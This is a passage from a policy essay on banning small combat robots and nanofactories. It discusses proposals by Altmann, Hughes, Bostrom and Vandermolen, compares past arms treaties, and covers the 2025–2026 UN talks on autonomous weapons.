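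In Treder's reading, Altmann's 2006 book presents global institutions that override national governments as the only coherent response to molecular manufacturing. Treder called this the book's most controversial thesis, in a review that Airminded quotes. Altmann was more cautious in the 2005 report, where he wrote that the new technologies "could act as a catalyst" for such a change, which he expected to come step by step.

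People have argued before that only a world force could prevent disaster, first about bombers and then about atomic bombs. According to Airminded, France supported an international air force in the early 1930s, and the Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put atomic energy under international control. Neither came about, and the world has survived. That is a reason to doubt the argument, but a weak reason to dismiss the danger, since bombers destroyed dozens of cities in the decade after the air force proposal failed.

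### Gubrud's security system and Hughes's regulator

Gubrud reached a similar conclusion by starting from the risk of war rather than from inspection. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he argued that separate armies within reach of each other could drift into an arms race and a war even if their governments had no quarrel. He thought countries would ultimately need an "integrated international security system", in effect a single global regime. He distinguished this from a world government, which he feared could become a tyranny. Under his system, countries would agree on international laws and norms but keep their own laws and customs at home.

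This distinction is easier to maintain when monitors watch factories than when they watch people. An official who measures a factory's electricity use and counts its products learns little about how the workers live, but a system that listens to everyone reveals who is ill, who prays and who opposes the government, even if its founding treaty requires respect for local customs. Gubrud also did not explain who would command the system's forces or what would stop a powerful member from leaving.

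In *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats*, James Hughes (2007), who taught public policy at Trinity College in Connecticut, proposed one regulator for nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI. He was answering Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research. He agreed with Joy about the danger but thought governments would never give up technologies with so many peaceful uses. He added that defenders have to study a weapon to protect people from it.

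Hughes wanted international agencies to monitor laboratories and companies, backed by sanctions and ultimately military force. They would have to monitor more invasively than the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants, because a dangerous nanotechnology or biology laboratory can be much smaller than a nuclear weapons facility. He thought even inspectors with the right to search any place at any time would miss many of these laboratories.

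He therefore relied largely on automatic monitoring and control of equipment. His most practical example is a proposal by the Harvard biologist George Church for DNA synthesisers, machines that build genes to order. Each synthesiser would carry an electronic locator and be designed not to make dangerous germs. Manufacturers would sell them only to approved laboratories, and an international authority would keep a register.

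There is no single specialised machine, like the synthesiser, that everyone needs to make small robots by today's methods. The World Health Organization's network for detecting epidemics, another of Hughes's models, fits these robots even less well. It works because diseases spread and make people ill, whereas a box of robots does not spread or hurt anyone until somebody opens it.

### Would partial inspection be enough?

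Altmann's inspection plan relies on site visits and mostly on the naked eye, which suggests that partial inspection would be enough for now. His closing argument is about a later period, when dangerous devices might be too small and too common for such visits to work.

Armed forces have also accepted more inspection than the argument implies. Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention can cover military bases. But Hughes points out that the United States and Russia never agreed to "anytime, anywhere" inspections of their nuclear facilities in the arms treaties of the early 1990s. They used less certain verification methods and still removed thousands of warheads from service.

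The case for a world monopoly of force is strong only if a violation too small for ordinary inspectors to find could decide a war. A hidden crate of robots could kill a president or blind a radar station, but it could not defeat a large country's army. A hidden nanofactory might defeat one if it could copy itself and fill warehouses with weapons within days. Altmann's conclusion is therefore much better supported for molecular manufacturing than for small robots made in ordinary factories.

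Even then, an international force might fail where national armies had failed. Altmann thought peacekeepers could do without the weapons he wanted to ban, because the small gain in fighting power would not outweigh an arms race and the spread of the weapons to terrorists. This is plausible for peacekeepers facing a militia, but a force facing a government that had secretly built a billion robots might need similar weapons, and someone would then have to inspect that force.

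If each robot kills only one person, states could accept that partial inspection will miss some secret services and individuals, just as they accept that police do not prevent every murder. The same gaps would be unacceptable for the weapon Bostrom considers, which would let one person kill the population of a city.

### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a drawn ball back.

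Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not confiscate all the glass, and the method would soon leak. Punishment would not deter everyone. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city whatever the consequences for themselves, which means more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. He calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

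Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police cannot reliably prevent crimes, no authority can reliably make states cooperate on the most serious issues, and people have widely different motives. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

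If destruction became this easy, police would have to catch attackers while they were still preparing. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to a computer centre, where AI classifies the wearer's hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, an officer watches the video and can question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors.

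The system blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Other software and people watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the tags' Orwellian name to remind readers of what else a government could do with them. In a footnote, he suggests a smaller version in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear the tags.

He argues that governments would have to start building the surveillance system before the danger appeared, because it would take years to build and the warning might come only days or hours before somebody used the new weapon. A country that refused to take part on privacy grounds could also endanger everyone else, so he thinks some threats would require both universal surveillance and a global authority able to impose it.

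### What AI has done to the cost

Bostrom calculated that such a system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year. That figure is a budget, not a prediction of the price. It allows only 1.6 cents per person per hour to pay for the tag, the data link, storage, software and officers.

Human officers could never do this surveillance at that price, because watching one person around the clock would take almost five officers, each working 1,800 hours a year.

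AI has brought the cost much closer to Bostrom's budget. In July 2025 Google charged 10 cents per million tokens, the units a model reads text and images in, for its low-cost Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A video frame took 66 tokens at low resolution and 258 at normal resolution, so examining one frame every second cost about 2.4 or 9.3 cents an hour, or roughly $210 to $810 per person per year. Both figures exceed the whole budget, but a real system could skip frames where nothing changed, such as when people are asleep, and a government buying on this scale would expect a discount.

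False alarms are harder to get rid of. Suppose the software wrongly flagged each person just once a year. In a world of 8 billion people, officers would receive about 22 million false alarms a day. If each took five minutes to check, about 230,000 officers would have to work an eight-hour shift every day.

If one person in a million were planning an attack and the software flagged each plotter once, officers would still see a million false alarms for each real one. Bostrom thought that after the loss of several great cities, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Even by that standard, the software would raise ten thousand times too many false alarms for officers to act without checking each one.

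Small robots would be especially hard to judge on video. Someone soldering a motor to a tiny circuit board could be building a toy, repairing a hearing aid or making a weapon. The work becomes suspicious mainly when the person adds an explosive or a poison, which may take only a minute. With a nanofactory, the video might show only someone pressing a button.

### Could small robots devastate a civilisation?

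Bostrom's threshold is one way to test whether his argument applies to small robots. If one person in a million became an attacker and the attackers together had to kill 15 percent of the population, each would have to kill 150,000 people. Even if every robot found and killed one victim, each attacker would need 150,000 robots. Building that many by hand, at one hour per robot, would take 17 years of nonstop work.

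An unrestricted nanofactory would remove this obstacle. If each robot weighed a gram, 150,000 of them would weigh 150 kilograms. At Drexler's estimate of 100 megajoules per kilogram, making them would take about 4 megawatt-hours, roughly what many households use in a year.

Small robots from ordinary workshops therefore endanger individuals but do not justify watching everyone. Robots from home nanofactories might meet Bostrom's threshold, which would give governments a strong reason to watch the nanofactories. This would be cheaper and less intrusive than watching people, as long as the factories remained few and their locks held. If those controls failed, there would again be a case for watching people.

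States could reach the threshold without any lone attackers. Bostrom names atomically precise manufacturing and vast swarms of killer drones among the technologies that might make a surprise attack attractive to governments. He doubts that watching citizens would do much to reduce this danger. Surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but it could also make war worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda.

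He looks to global governance to prevent such wars. An effective authority could order states to give up the weapons, and it could inspect as intrusively as necessary. For the narrow purpose of preventing devastation, he accepts that a dominant superpower could impose this on everyone else. Gubrud's system would rest on mutual agreement, so the two proposals might involve similar inspections but would distribute power very differently.

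### Bostrom's critics

Some critics reject Bostrom's premises. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe and that continued technological development may not be inevitable. The point about motives matters less for a weapon so powerful that one attacker might be enough, but it matters a great deal for small robots, because the number of deaths would depend on how many people chose to attack.

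Another essay on the forum, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, criticised Bostrom's plan as a "one-size-fits-all antidote". A commenter replied that Bostrom also discusses the dangers of surveillance and world government, and the essayist conceded the point. Bostrom presents his argument only as one reason for more surveillance and does not decide whether the reasons against it are stronger.

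In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković raised the possibility that surveillance could create the people it is meant to stop. He named the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity, and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which more surveillance leads to oppression, oppression drives more people to extremes, and governments respond with still more surveillance.

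How much this matters depends on how well the surveillance works. If r is the factor by which it multiplies the number of would-be attackers and d is the share of them that it stops, then

attacks with surveillance ÷ attacks without it = r × (1 − d)

Ćirković warns that surveillance could itself create attackers. He supports this with a novel and scholarship on totalitarian rule, but doesn't estimate how many it would create. A system that stops half of all attackers does no good if it doubles their number, while one that stops 99 percent would be useless only if it multiplied their number by a hundred. His warning is therefore most serious for a patchy system that annoys everyone and catches few attackers, which a government would probably have during the years it took to build a complete one.

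Ćirković would first map which technologies are likely to be dangerous and try to draw people away from extreme movements. For small robots, Altmann and others have already done much of the mapping. Reducing the number of extremists might help more with small robots than with Bostrom's bombs. Bostrom estimated that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might lower the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5 or 10 percent, because a few attackers could still be enough. But if each attacker can kill only a few people, halving the number of attackers roughly halves the deaths.

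### When the watchers become the danger

Bostrom himself describes many of the political dangers. Surveillance could protect a dictatorship from rebellion or help an intolerant majority force its views on everyone else. People who knew the system recorded every word might stop saying anything unusual. If a world government adopted a harmful ideology, it might never permit the experiments that would reveal a better way to live, and nobody could move abroad to escape it.

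A government could build the surveillance system and leave it mostly switched off until a threat appeared. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government would only have to switch it on. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the system, and showing each official only the information needed for a given decision. He also argues that a system designed carefully in calm times could keep a government from building a worse one in a panic. But a frightened government could also take over the carefully designed system and remove its safeguards, which would be quicker than building one from nothing.

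Treder and Phoenix count oppressive world rule among the possible global catastrophes, and it should be weighed against the disasters that surveillance is supposed to prevent. Suppose that lasting tyranny and mass killing were equally bad, and that surveillance reduced the chance of mass killing this century from 3 percent to 1 percent. Surveillance would then do more harm than good if it raised the chance of tyranny by more than two percentage points. Nobody knows the real numbers. But as long as individuals cannot make small robots by the hundred thousand, watching everyone to enforce a robot ban would have little benefit to weigh against the risk of tyranny.

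A ban would affect scientists before most other people. Hughes wanted authorities to review certain kinds of research before publication and remove dangerous details. Hughes also wanted intelligence monitoring of scientific journals to identify risky work and the people doing it. A biologist studying how beetles fly might choose another subject to avoid suspicion. Censorship can also backfire. Bostrom notes that the dispute over restricting publication of bird flu research may have drawn more attention to the results than ordinary publication would have.

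Hughes argued that his regulator would not amount to a ban on research, because most twentieth-century innovation came from large laboratories that were already regulated. He also wanted public money for defences and safer designs, which could speed up research in those fields. This is a good answer to the claim that regulation stops progress, but secrecy would still do harm, because scientists cannot correct a mistake or develop a defence if censors have removed the details they need.

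He also argued that freedom makes a ban easier to enforce. Unions, journalists and civic groups in open societies can raise the alarm about a suspicious laboratory, while the main dangers come from secret military programmes and from groups that hide in closed countries. This is a strong argument for protecting whistleblowers and against watching everyone. To report an illegal robot programme, an engineer has to contact an inspector without the government finding out, and could hardly do so while wearing a government microphone.

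### The conflict over tiny sensors

Tiny sensors could help inspectors find forbidden robots, but Altmann's proposed ban on sensors smaller than 3 to 5 centimetres would prohibit them. He feared that such sensors would make surprise attacks easier, and that state agencies would adopt those designed for the battlefield to eavesdrop on people and track them. If the sensors became cheap, companies and criminals would use them too.

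At a declared site the conflict mostly disappears, because a known sensor does not have to be small. Altmann's ban would allow inspectors to leave a suitcase-sized monitor beside a factory gate. In 1988 he founded a project in Bochum to test whether such equipment could detect tanks, lorries and military aircraft from sound, ground vibrations and magnetic fields. But a robot weighing a few grams would hardly shake the ground, so monitors for a robot ban would have to rely on cameras and scanners at doors and gates.

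At undeclared sites, inspectors might want to hide sensors from the government they are checking. A country that found such a sensor could not easily tell whether it was there to enforce a treaty or to guide a missile. A treaty that allowed hidden sensors would also give spies an excuse. It is safer to let inspectors use only sensors that the host country knows about, and to accept that they will miss some secret sites.

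If each sensor could detect a small flying robot from 10 metres away, covering a city of 1,000 square kilometres would take more than 3 million sensors, or at least 3,200 per square kilometre. Those would cover only the streets and open spaces, and every room would need its own sensor. Sensors good enough to recognise a robot the size of a fly would probably also recognise people and overhear them. Putting detectors only at likely targets, such as parliaments and power stations, would be far less intrusive.

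Altmann was willing to exempt the police from the sensor ban but was stricter about police robots. He thought preventing misuse would require police either to give up robots entirely or to accept very strict limits on what the robots could do and how many there were. The difference makes some sense, because a robot can enter a house on its own and follow a suspect from room to room, while a hidden microphone requires an officer to go in and place it. But a court would need to control police use of both sensors and robots, since either can record a private conversation.

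An exemption for the police also creates a stock of sensors that an army could borrow. Altmann saw a similar problem with armed police vehicles and wanted limits on them to prevent a military build-up disguised as policing. Similar limits for sensors would cap the number the police may own and let inspectors count them. A few thousand would probably be enough for a country's criminal investigations, while an army covering a battlefield or a government listening to a whole city would need millions.

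## Would states accept a ban, and who would enforce it?

Inspectors can start work only after states agree to let them in, and the countries best able to build small combat robots would give up the most under a ban. Altmann nevertheless argued in 2005 that the leading power, then the United States, could safely show restraint and would gain from limits. Cheap robots help a weak army more than a strong one, because the strong one has more costly radars, ships and aircraft to lose. If the United States refused, he thought other countries could conclude a treaty without it.

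A country that is ahead may instead expect to stay ahead, and so see a limit as helping its rivals. A lead can also shrink while a government hesitates. By 2026 no country led in small drones overall. Chinese companies made most of the world's civilian models, while Russia and Ukraine had the most practice in using armed ones. Restraint by one country now achieves less than Altmann hoped, though a limit on all countries may appeal more to governments that cannot count on taking the lead.

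### Vandermolen's plan for American leadership

In *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security* (2006), Vandermolen, a US Navy intelligence officer, proposed that the United States lead the regulation of molecular manufacturing without trying to control it alone. His reasons were partly practical. Europe, Japan, Korea, China and India all had research programmes, and he cited a report that China's nanotechnology budget was only $100 million smaller than the American one. A purely American project might fall behind rivals that drew on scientists everywhere. Even if the United States developed the technology first, he argued, other countries would resent it as the only power that had it.

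He wanted an international organisation to build the first nanofactory. It would then hand out locked nanofactories of the kind the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had designed, concentrating on the poorest regions. Governments that started their own programmes could lose access to these nanofactories.

Vandermolen rejected two alternatives, leaving the technology to the market and banning research on it. He called the first "a strategy of hope" and compared it to giving every country nuclear reactors and assuming that none would make bombs. He expected several programmes to succeed at different times, and whoever was ahead to be the least willing to accept rules. A research ban would fail, he argued, because poor countries would want the clean water, housing and electricity that the technology promised. A country would also have no defence against one that cheated unless it had secretly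 broken the ban itself.

Vandermolen's own plan begins with a "closely guarded crash development program", which any country left out would probably treat as the start of an arms race. He conceded that including rivals would make the work very hard to keep secret. He also expected molecular manufacturing to hurt the economies of oil exporters and countries that depend on mass production. His main example was China, which would have little reason to help. A ban on small combat robots would require much less of states, since it threatens nobody's main exports.

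### Reynolds's case against prohibition

Reynolds compared three policies: prohibiting research on molecular manufacturing, confining it to the military, and regulating it lightly while encouraging civilian work. He found four problems with prohibition:

- **Definition:** a ban on assemblers alone would allow most of the research needed to build one, while a broader ban would cover chip-making and much of biotechnology.
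- **Concealment:** researchers use computers and microscopes that a laboratory can build for itself, so investigators have no enrichment plant or unusual chemical to look for.
- **Bureaucracy:** scientists would need approval for any work near the forbidden area, which would slow honest research without stopping secret projects.
- **Perfection:** a ban that stopped 99.999 percent of the research could leave a few hostile states with a monopoly, and everyone else without countermeasures.

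These are good objections to a research ban like Howard's, but they apply less to a ban on small robots. An inspector can check a robot's size with a ruler, and scientists need no permit if research stays legal. Concealment remains a serious problem, but enforcement needs to be perfect only if a single cheating state could win a war, as one with a self-copying nanofactory might.

Reynolds also accepted that telltale equipment would appear once the technology matured, though he thought this would be too late for a research ban. It might be early enough for a weapons ban, because inspectors could look for the equipment before an army had built its stockpile.

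Reynolds understood why governments might prefer a military monopoly. In the nineteenth century, steamships and repeating firearms gave Western powers an enormous advantage over the rest of the world. A government could draw researchers into secret projects and pass a law like the US Atomic Energy Act, under which some information is classified from the moment someone discovers it. But technology spreads, so a military that wants to keep a technology from enemies has to keep it from almost everyone. He described a small company with no government contracts that ran into the atomic secrecy rules when it tried to patent an invention.

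For arms control, a military monopoly would be the worst of the three policies, because it would put the technology in the places where governments least want foreign inspectors. Light civilian regulation avoids that problem but does nothing about foreign armies. A country could regulate civilian use lightly and still join a strict treaty on weapons.

### Is the technology too widespread?

Older arms treaties mostly relied on counting things that only armies owned, such as missiles and tanks. Nanotechnology is a collection of methods used by chemists, chip makers and drug companies, often together with biotechnology and computing. A small laboratory can afford much of the equipment, and governments pay for the research to keep their industries competitive. The term "dual use" understates the problem, because the same material or process may have dozens of uses.

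The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that a treaty can ban some weapons without banning the materials they share with civilian industry. Phosgene was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, and the convention lets factories keep using it. A treaty on small robots would likewise not have to control all nanotechnology.

Things that alarm other countries without being weapons are harder to deal with. A state with ten million unarmed, insect-sized robots, or with one very productive nanofactory, may have built no weapons, but its neighbours would still worry about what it could do in a week. Altmann's 2005 rule covers the unarmed robots, but no size limit covers the factory.

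### Lasers, missile defences and landmines

Three earlier treaties show what makes states accept limits and keep to them. States adopted the protocol on blinding laser weapons in October 1995. It bans the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not their development or production, and it has no inspectors.

Those weapons were close to deployment. A Chinese company was already offering one for sale, and the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted system in the month that states adopted the protocol. But armies had little need for them, since a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him. The protocol also did not ban range-finders and other military lasers. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have joined it, the United States last, in 2009. A state that cheated by keeping a secret stock would gain little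 from it, and blinded soldiers would soon be evidence that the weapons had been used.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences that both its members wanted. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit themselves to two sites each for shooting down long-range missiles, later reduced to one, with at most 100 interceptors per site. They also promised not to develop or test such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each side could check the other by satellite because the radars these defences needed were enormous.

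The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, which shows that rivals can keep to a limit that applies from the development stage. Both sides kept to it while they feared that missile defences would only make the other build more missiles. Once the United States wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, it gave six months' notice and left in June 2002.

Landmines were more useful than blinding lasers, and armies already had millions of them. The 1997 convention forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. It relies mainly on annual reports by governments, which campaign groups check against what they find on the ground. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

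The landmine convention did best where countries felt safe. After Russia laid mines across much of Ukraine, five of Russia's neighbours judged that the danger had grown and that they might need mines on their own borders. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left the convention between December 2025 and February 2026, although its rules had not changed.

Armed drones the size of insects are most like blinding lasers, because no army depends on them and larger weapons can do most of what they could do on a battlefield. But a secret service could kill someone with an insect-sized drone and leave much less evidence than a laser attack that blinded a regiment. Hand-sized and larger drones are now more like landmines, because armies value them far more than insect-sized ones.

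### Armed drones by the million

In 2020, fighters in Libya used the Kargu-2, an armed Turkish quadcopter weighing about 7 kilograms. A UN panel of experts reported the following year that such weapons had hunted retreating soldiers, and that their makers had programmed them to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen and killed anyone by itself. The manufacturer said an operator must approve each attack.

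The war in Ukraine turned small drones into a mass weapon. The most common kind is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a cheap quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. A pilot wearing video goggles steers it into the target. Ukraine's defence ministry bought more than 1.5 million FPV drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025, more than 12,000 a day. In June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukrainian industry could make more than 8 million drones of all types a year but lacked the money.

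Other armies are copying this. The Pentagon planned to buy 30,000 small attack drones for about $5,000 each in the first phase of a programme, from February to July 2026, followed by bigger orders at lower prices. *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) also lists Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars among the places where autonomous weapons, especially drones, are spreading.

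Drones have also carried out the kind of surprise attack that Altmann feared. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 of them from lorries deep inside Russia, next to air bases with long-range bombers. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20, half of them destroyed. Some of the bombers belonged to Russia's nuclear forces. The attack could convince a nuclear power that it needs limits on small drones, but it could also convince weaker countries never to give them up.

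These numbers mean that a size limit would now remove more weapons from arsenals than in 2005, when Altmann's would have removed almost none. A common FPV drone with 7-inch propellers is roughly 47 centimetres diagonally from tip to tip, and one with 10-inch propellers is about 68 centimetres. A minimum size of half a metre, the strictest limit he considered, would outlaw the smaller type but allow the larger, more destructive one, and armies could get round it by fitting longer propellers.

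No army at war would now accept a minimum size of two metres for combat robots, but a minimum of 0.2 metres would still require armies to give up almost nothing. It is uncertain whether an early treaty would have survived the war in Ukraine. When Ukraine was short of artillery shells, its government would have been under great pressure to leave a treaty that kept it from using drones costing a few hundred dollars.

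### What the Geneva talks decided

The main international talks that might restrict some of these drones are about autonomy and take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the framework treaty to which states added the blinding-laser protocol. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement on autonomous weapons. One draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), would have states refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use in line with the laws of war. A state could keep the minimum number of these weapons needed for training and for developing countermeasures, but would have to destroy them afterwards. The draft also covers "context-appropriate human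 judgement and control".

In March 2026 the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which campaigns against autonomous weapons. The American wording would demand less, because an operator can exercise care when launching a drone and then have no means of stopping it. The Dutch chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, was already predicting that states would miss the UN Secretary-General's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement, ThePrint reported.

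The experts adopted a final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of the chair's remarks to a later preparatory meeting. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text, which defines the weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. In another United Nations transcript, the delegate of Turkey, where the Kargu-2 comes from, says that the references to control create no new legal standard and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding agreement.

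Support was much broader in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Such resolutions carry political weight but do not oblige states to give up any weapon.

The convention's review conference in November was the chance to turn this support into negotiations. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a binding protocol. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) cites a campaigners' count of 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. The seven states wanted to finish negotiating within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026),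 which relays *Guardian* reporting. The talks ran through the night and ended just before five in the morning on 21 November.

The conference gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument by consensus, but states put off deciding whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling this a "significant achievement", while the Brazilian ambassador complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on immediate negotiations.

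The United States preferred voluntary rules to a treaty. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and it also raised procedural objections. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists Israel with them as an opponent.

China's position is less clear. Since 2018 it has said that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but a paper it submitted in 2022 defined unacceptable autonomous weapons very narrowly. One condition was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so a drone with a working off switch would fall outside the definition.

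Size seems to have played no part in the dispute. The draft clauses on manufacture and use depend on human control and the laws of war, and neither JURIST nor ABC News mentions a proposal for a minimum size. Even an insect-sized drone that chose its own victim would be legal to build under the draft if soldiers could use it lawfully. The exception for countermeasures would also need a specific number, since "minimum" could mean a dozen robots or a million.

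### A treaty without the main powers

States that want a ban can act without consensus. In 1996 negotiators under the same convention produced only weak new rules on landmines. Canada then invited willing governments to write their own treaty, and 122 of them signed it fourteen months later. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked agreement on the Arms Trade Treaty. Within days other countries took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

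Supporters of a ban on small robots could take either route, much as Altmann suggested. They could agree on clear rules, including a size limit, without weakening them to satisfy Russia or the United States. A treaty can also affect countries that don't join. The United States never joined the landmine convention, but for years it stayed close to many of its rules, and the international trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared. That influence has limits, as the United States showed in November 2024 when it agreed to supply Ukraine with these mines.

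Countries that refused to join would weaken a ban on small robots more than they weaken the ban on landmines. A farmer in Cambodia is safer when Cambodia and its neighbours give up mines, whatever Russia does. But a surprise attack with insect-sized robots would probably come from one of the few countries with the laboratories to make them, and those are the countries most likely to stay out. The treaty could still stop members from making the robots, selling parts for them or letting foreign armies store them. It would do little for stability between the great powers, which was one of Altmann's main reasons for wanting a ban.

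### After inspectors find a violation

Suppose the main powers do join and inspectors find a hidden factory making forbidden robots. Other states could leave the treaty and arm themselves, impose sanctions, prosecute the people responsible or use force. The table shows how long these responses have taken in past cases, several of which were unusually quick. It also shows how much a stock of weapons would grow in that time if it doubled at a steady rate.

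| Response | Example | Time | Growth if stock doubles daily | Growth if it doubles every 30 days | Growth if it doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions | Iraq after it invaded Kuwait, 1990 | 4 days | 16 times | 1.1 times | 1.01 times |
| Limited air strikes | Syria after the Douma chemical attack, 2018 | 7 days | 128 times | 1.2 times | 1.01 times |
| Leaving the treaty | Notice required by the Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | growth stops first | 8 times | 1.2 times |
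| Large-scale war | From the invasion of Kuwait to the air campaign, 1990–91 | 168 days | growth stops first | about 50 times | 1.4 times |
| Prosecution | First trial at the International Criminal Court, from arrest to verdict | 6 years | growth stops first | growth stops first | 64 times |

If the stock doubles once a year, every response except prosecution comes in time to matter. Ordinary drone factories are in this range, since Ukraine's planned purchases roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025. If the stock doubled every month, there would still be time for sanctions or air strikes, but a large war might come too late. If a nanofactory doubled its output every day, even a four-day response would be slow, and nobody could rely on governments to act that quickly. Governments also can't start responding until somebody notices the violation.

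The simplest response to cheating is to leave the treaty, which needs nobody's permission. The fear that others will arm too can deter a country that is only slightly ahead, but it deters one with a large lead much less. The right to leave also helps cheats, who can withdraw before inspectors find anything. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

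Governments can announce sanctions within days, but sanctions usually take years to hurt. They work by denying a country goods or income, and a nanofactory that needed little except carbon and electricity would reduce the country's need for both. Drone makers still need foreign parts, but some of those parts get through existing controls.

The Security Council is a further obstacle, since any of its five permanent members can veto sanctions. In 2017 Russia and China vetoed a resolution to punish Syria for using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons suspended some of Syria's voting rights in 2021, eight years after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, but this put little pressure on the government.

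States can avoid a veto by agreeing on the penalty beforehand. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any of the main parties could report a serious violation, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. A treaty on small robots could have a similar rule with a shorter deadline, but an accused country would then have less time to show that the inspectors had made a mistake.

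Prosecution is too slow to stop production, but it can deter people from taking part. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Iraq ingredients for mustard gas in the 1980s. An engineer who knows that a foreign court may one day investigate a robot programme has a reason to refuse the work or report it. The treaty would have to require each member to make building such robots a crime under its own law, because the International Criminal Court cannot currently prosecute people for building them. In 2017 the court's members agreed to add the use of blinding lasers to its list of war crimes, for countries that accept the change, but the list does not include merely possessing a forbidden weapon.

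An air force can quickly destroy a factory if it knows where the factory is. The 2018 strikes on Syria hit three sites linked to chemical weapons, yet inspectors were still finding undeclared bombs eight years later. A cubic metre of robots would be harder to hit, and a government expecting an attack could scatter nanofactories across many towns. States are unlikely to bomb a nuclear-armed country over a treaty violation, and most countries able to build advanced robots have nuclear weapons. Altmann proposed gradually establishing an international monopoly of force, but none exists and one could not be established in time for a crisis.

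The treaty could also let other countries prepare defences to use while diplomats argue. Vandermolen warned that countries obeying a research ban would be helpless against a cheat. The autonomous-weapons draft avoids this by allowing small stocks for work on countermeasures. A robot treaty could similarly let laboratories build a few hundred banned robots, under inspection, to test nets, sensors and jammers against them. Defences prepared in advance work faster than anything in the table, but they would offer only limited protection against a rival whose stock doubled every day.

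### Terrorists and other armed groups

Vandermolen expected the danger from individuals to grow along with the danger from states. People already write harmful computer viruses for the thrill of it, and he thought "nano hackers" might do the same with physical ones. Threats of withdrawal or sanctions would not deter them. Only police and courts could act against them, so a treaty would affect them mainly through national laws.

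Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and to make it a crime for them to acquire such weapons. Like the chemical and biological weapons conventions, it does not cover a robot with an ordinary explosive charge. The Council could adopt a similar resolution for small combat robots, which the great powers might accept more readily than limits on their own armies.

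Such laws would be most effective against insect-sized robots, because armies have none for terrorists to steal. It is already too late to control FPV drones this way. Armed groups can recruit people who learned to fly them in a war, and armies buy so many millions that soldiers can lose or sell thousands without anyone noticing. Limits on state arsenals would reduce that supply, but police and bodyguards would still have to protect people from drones that attackers build themselves.
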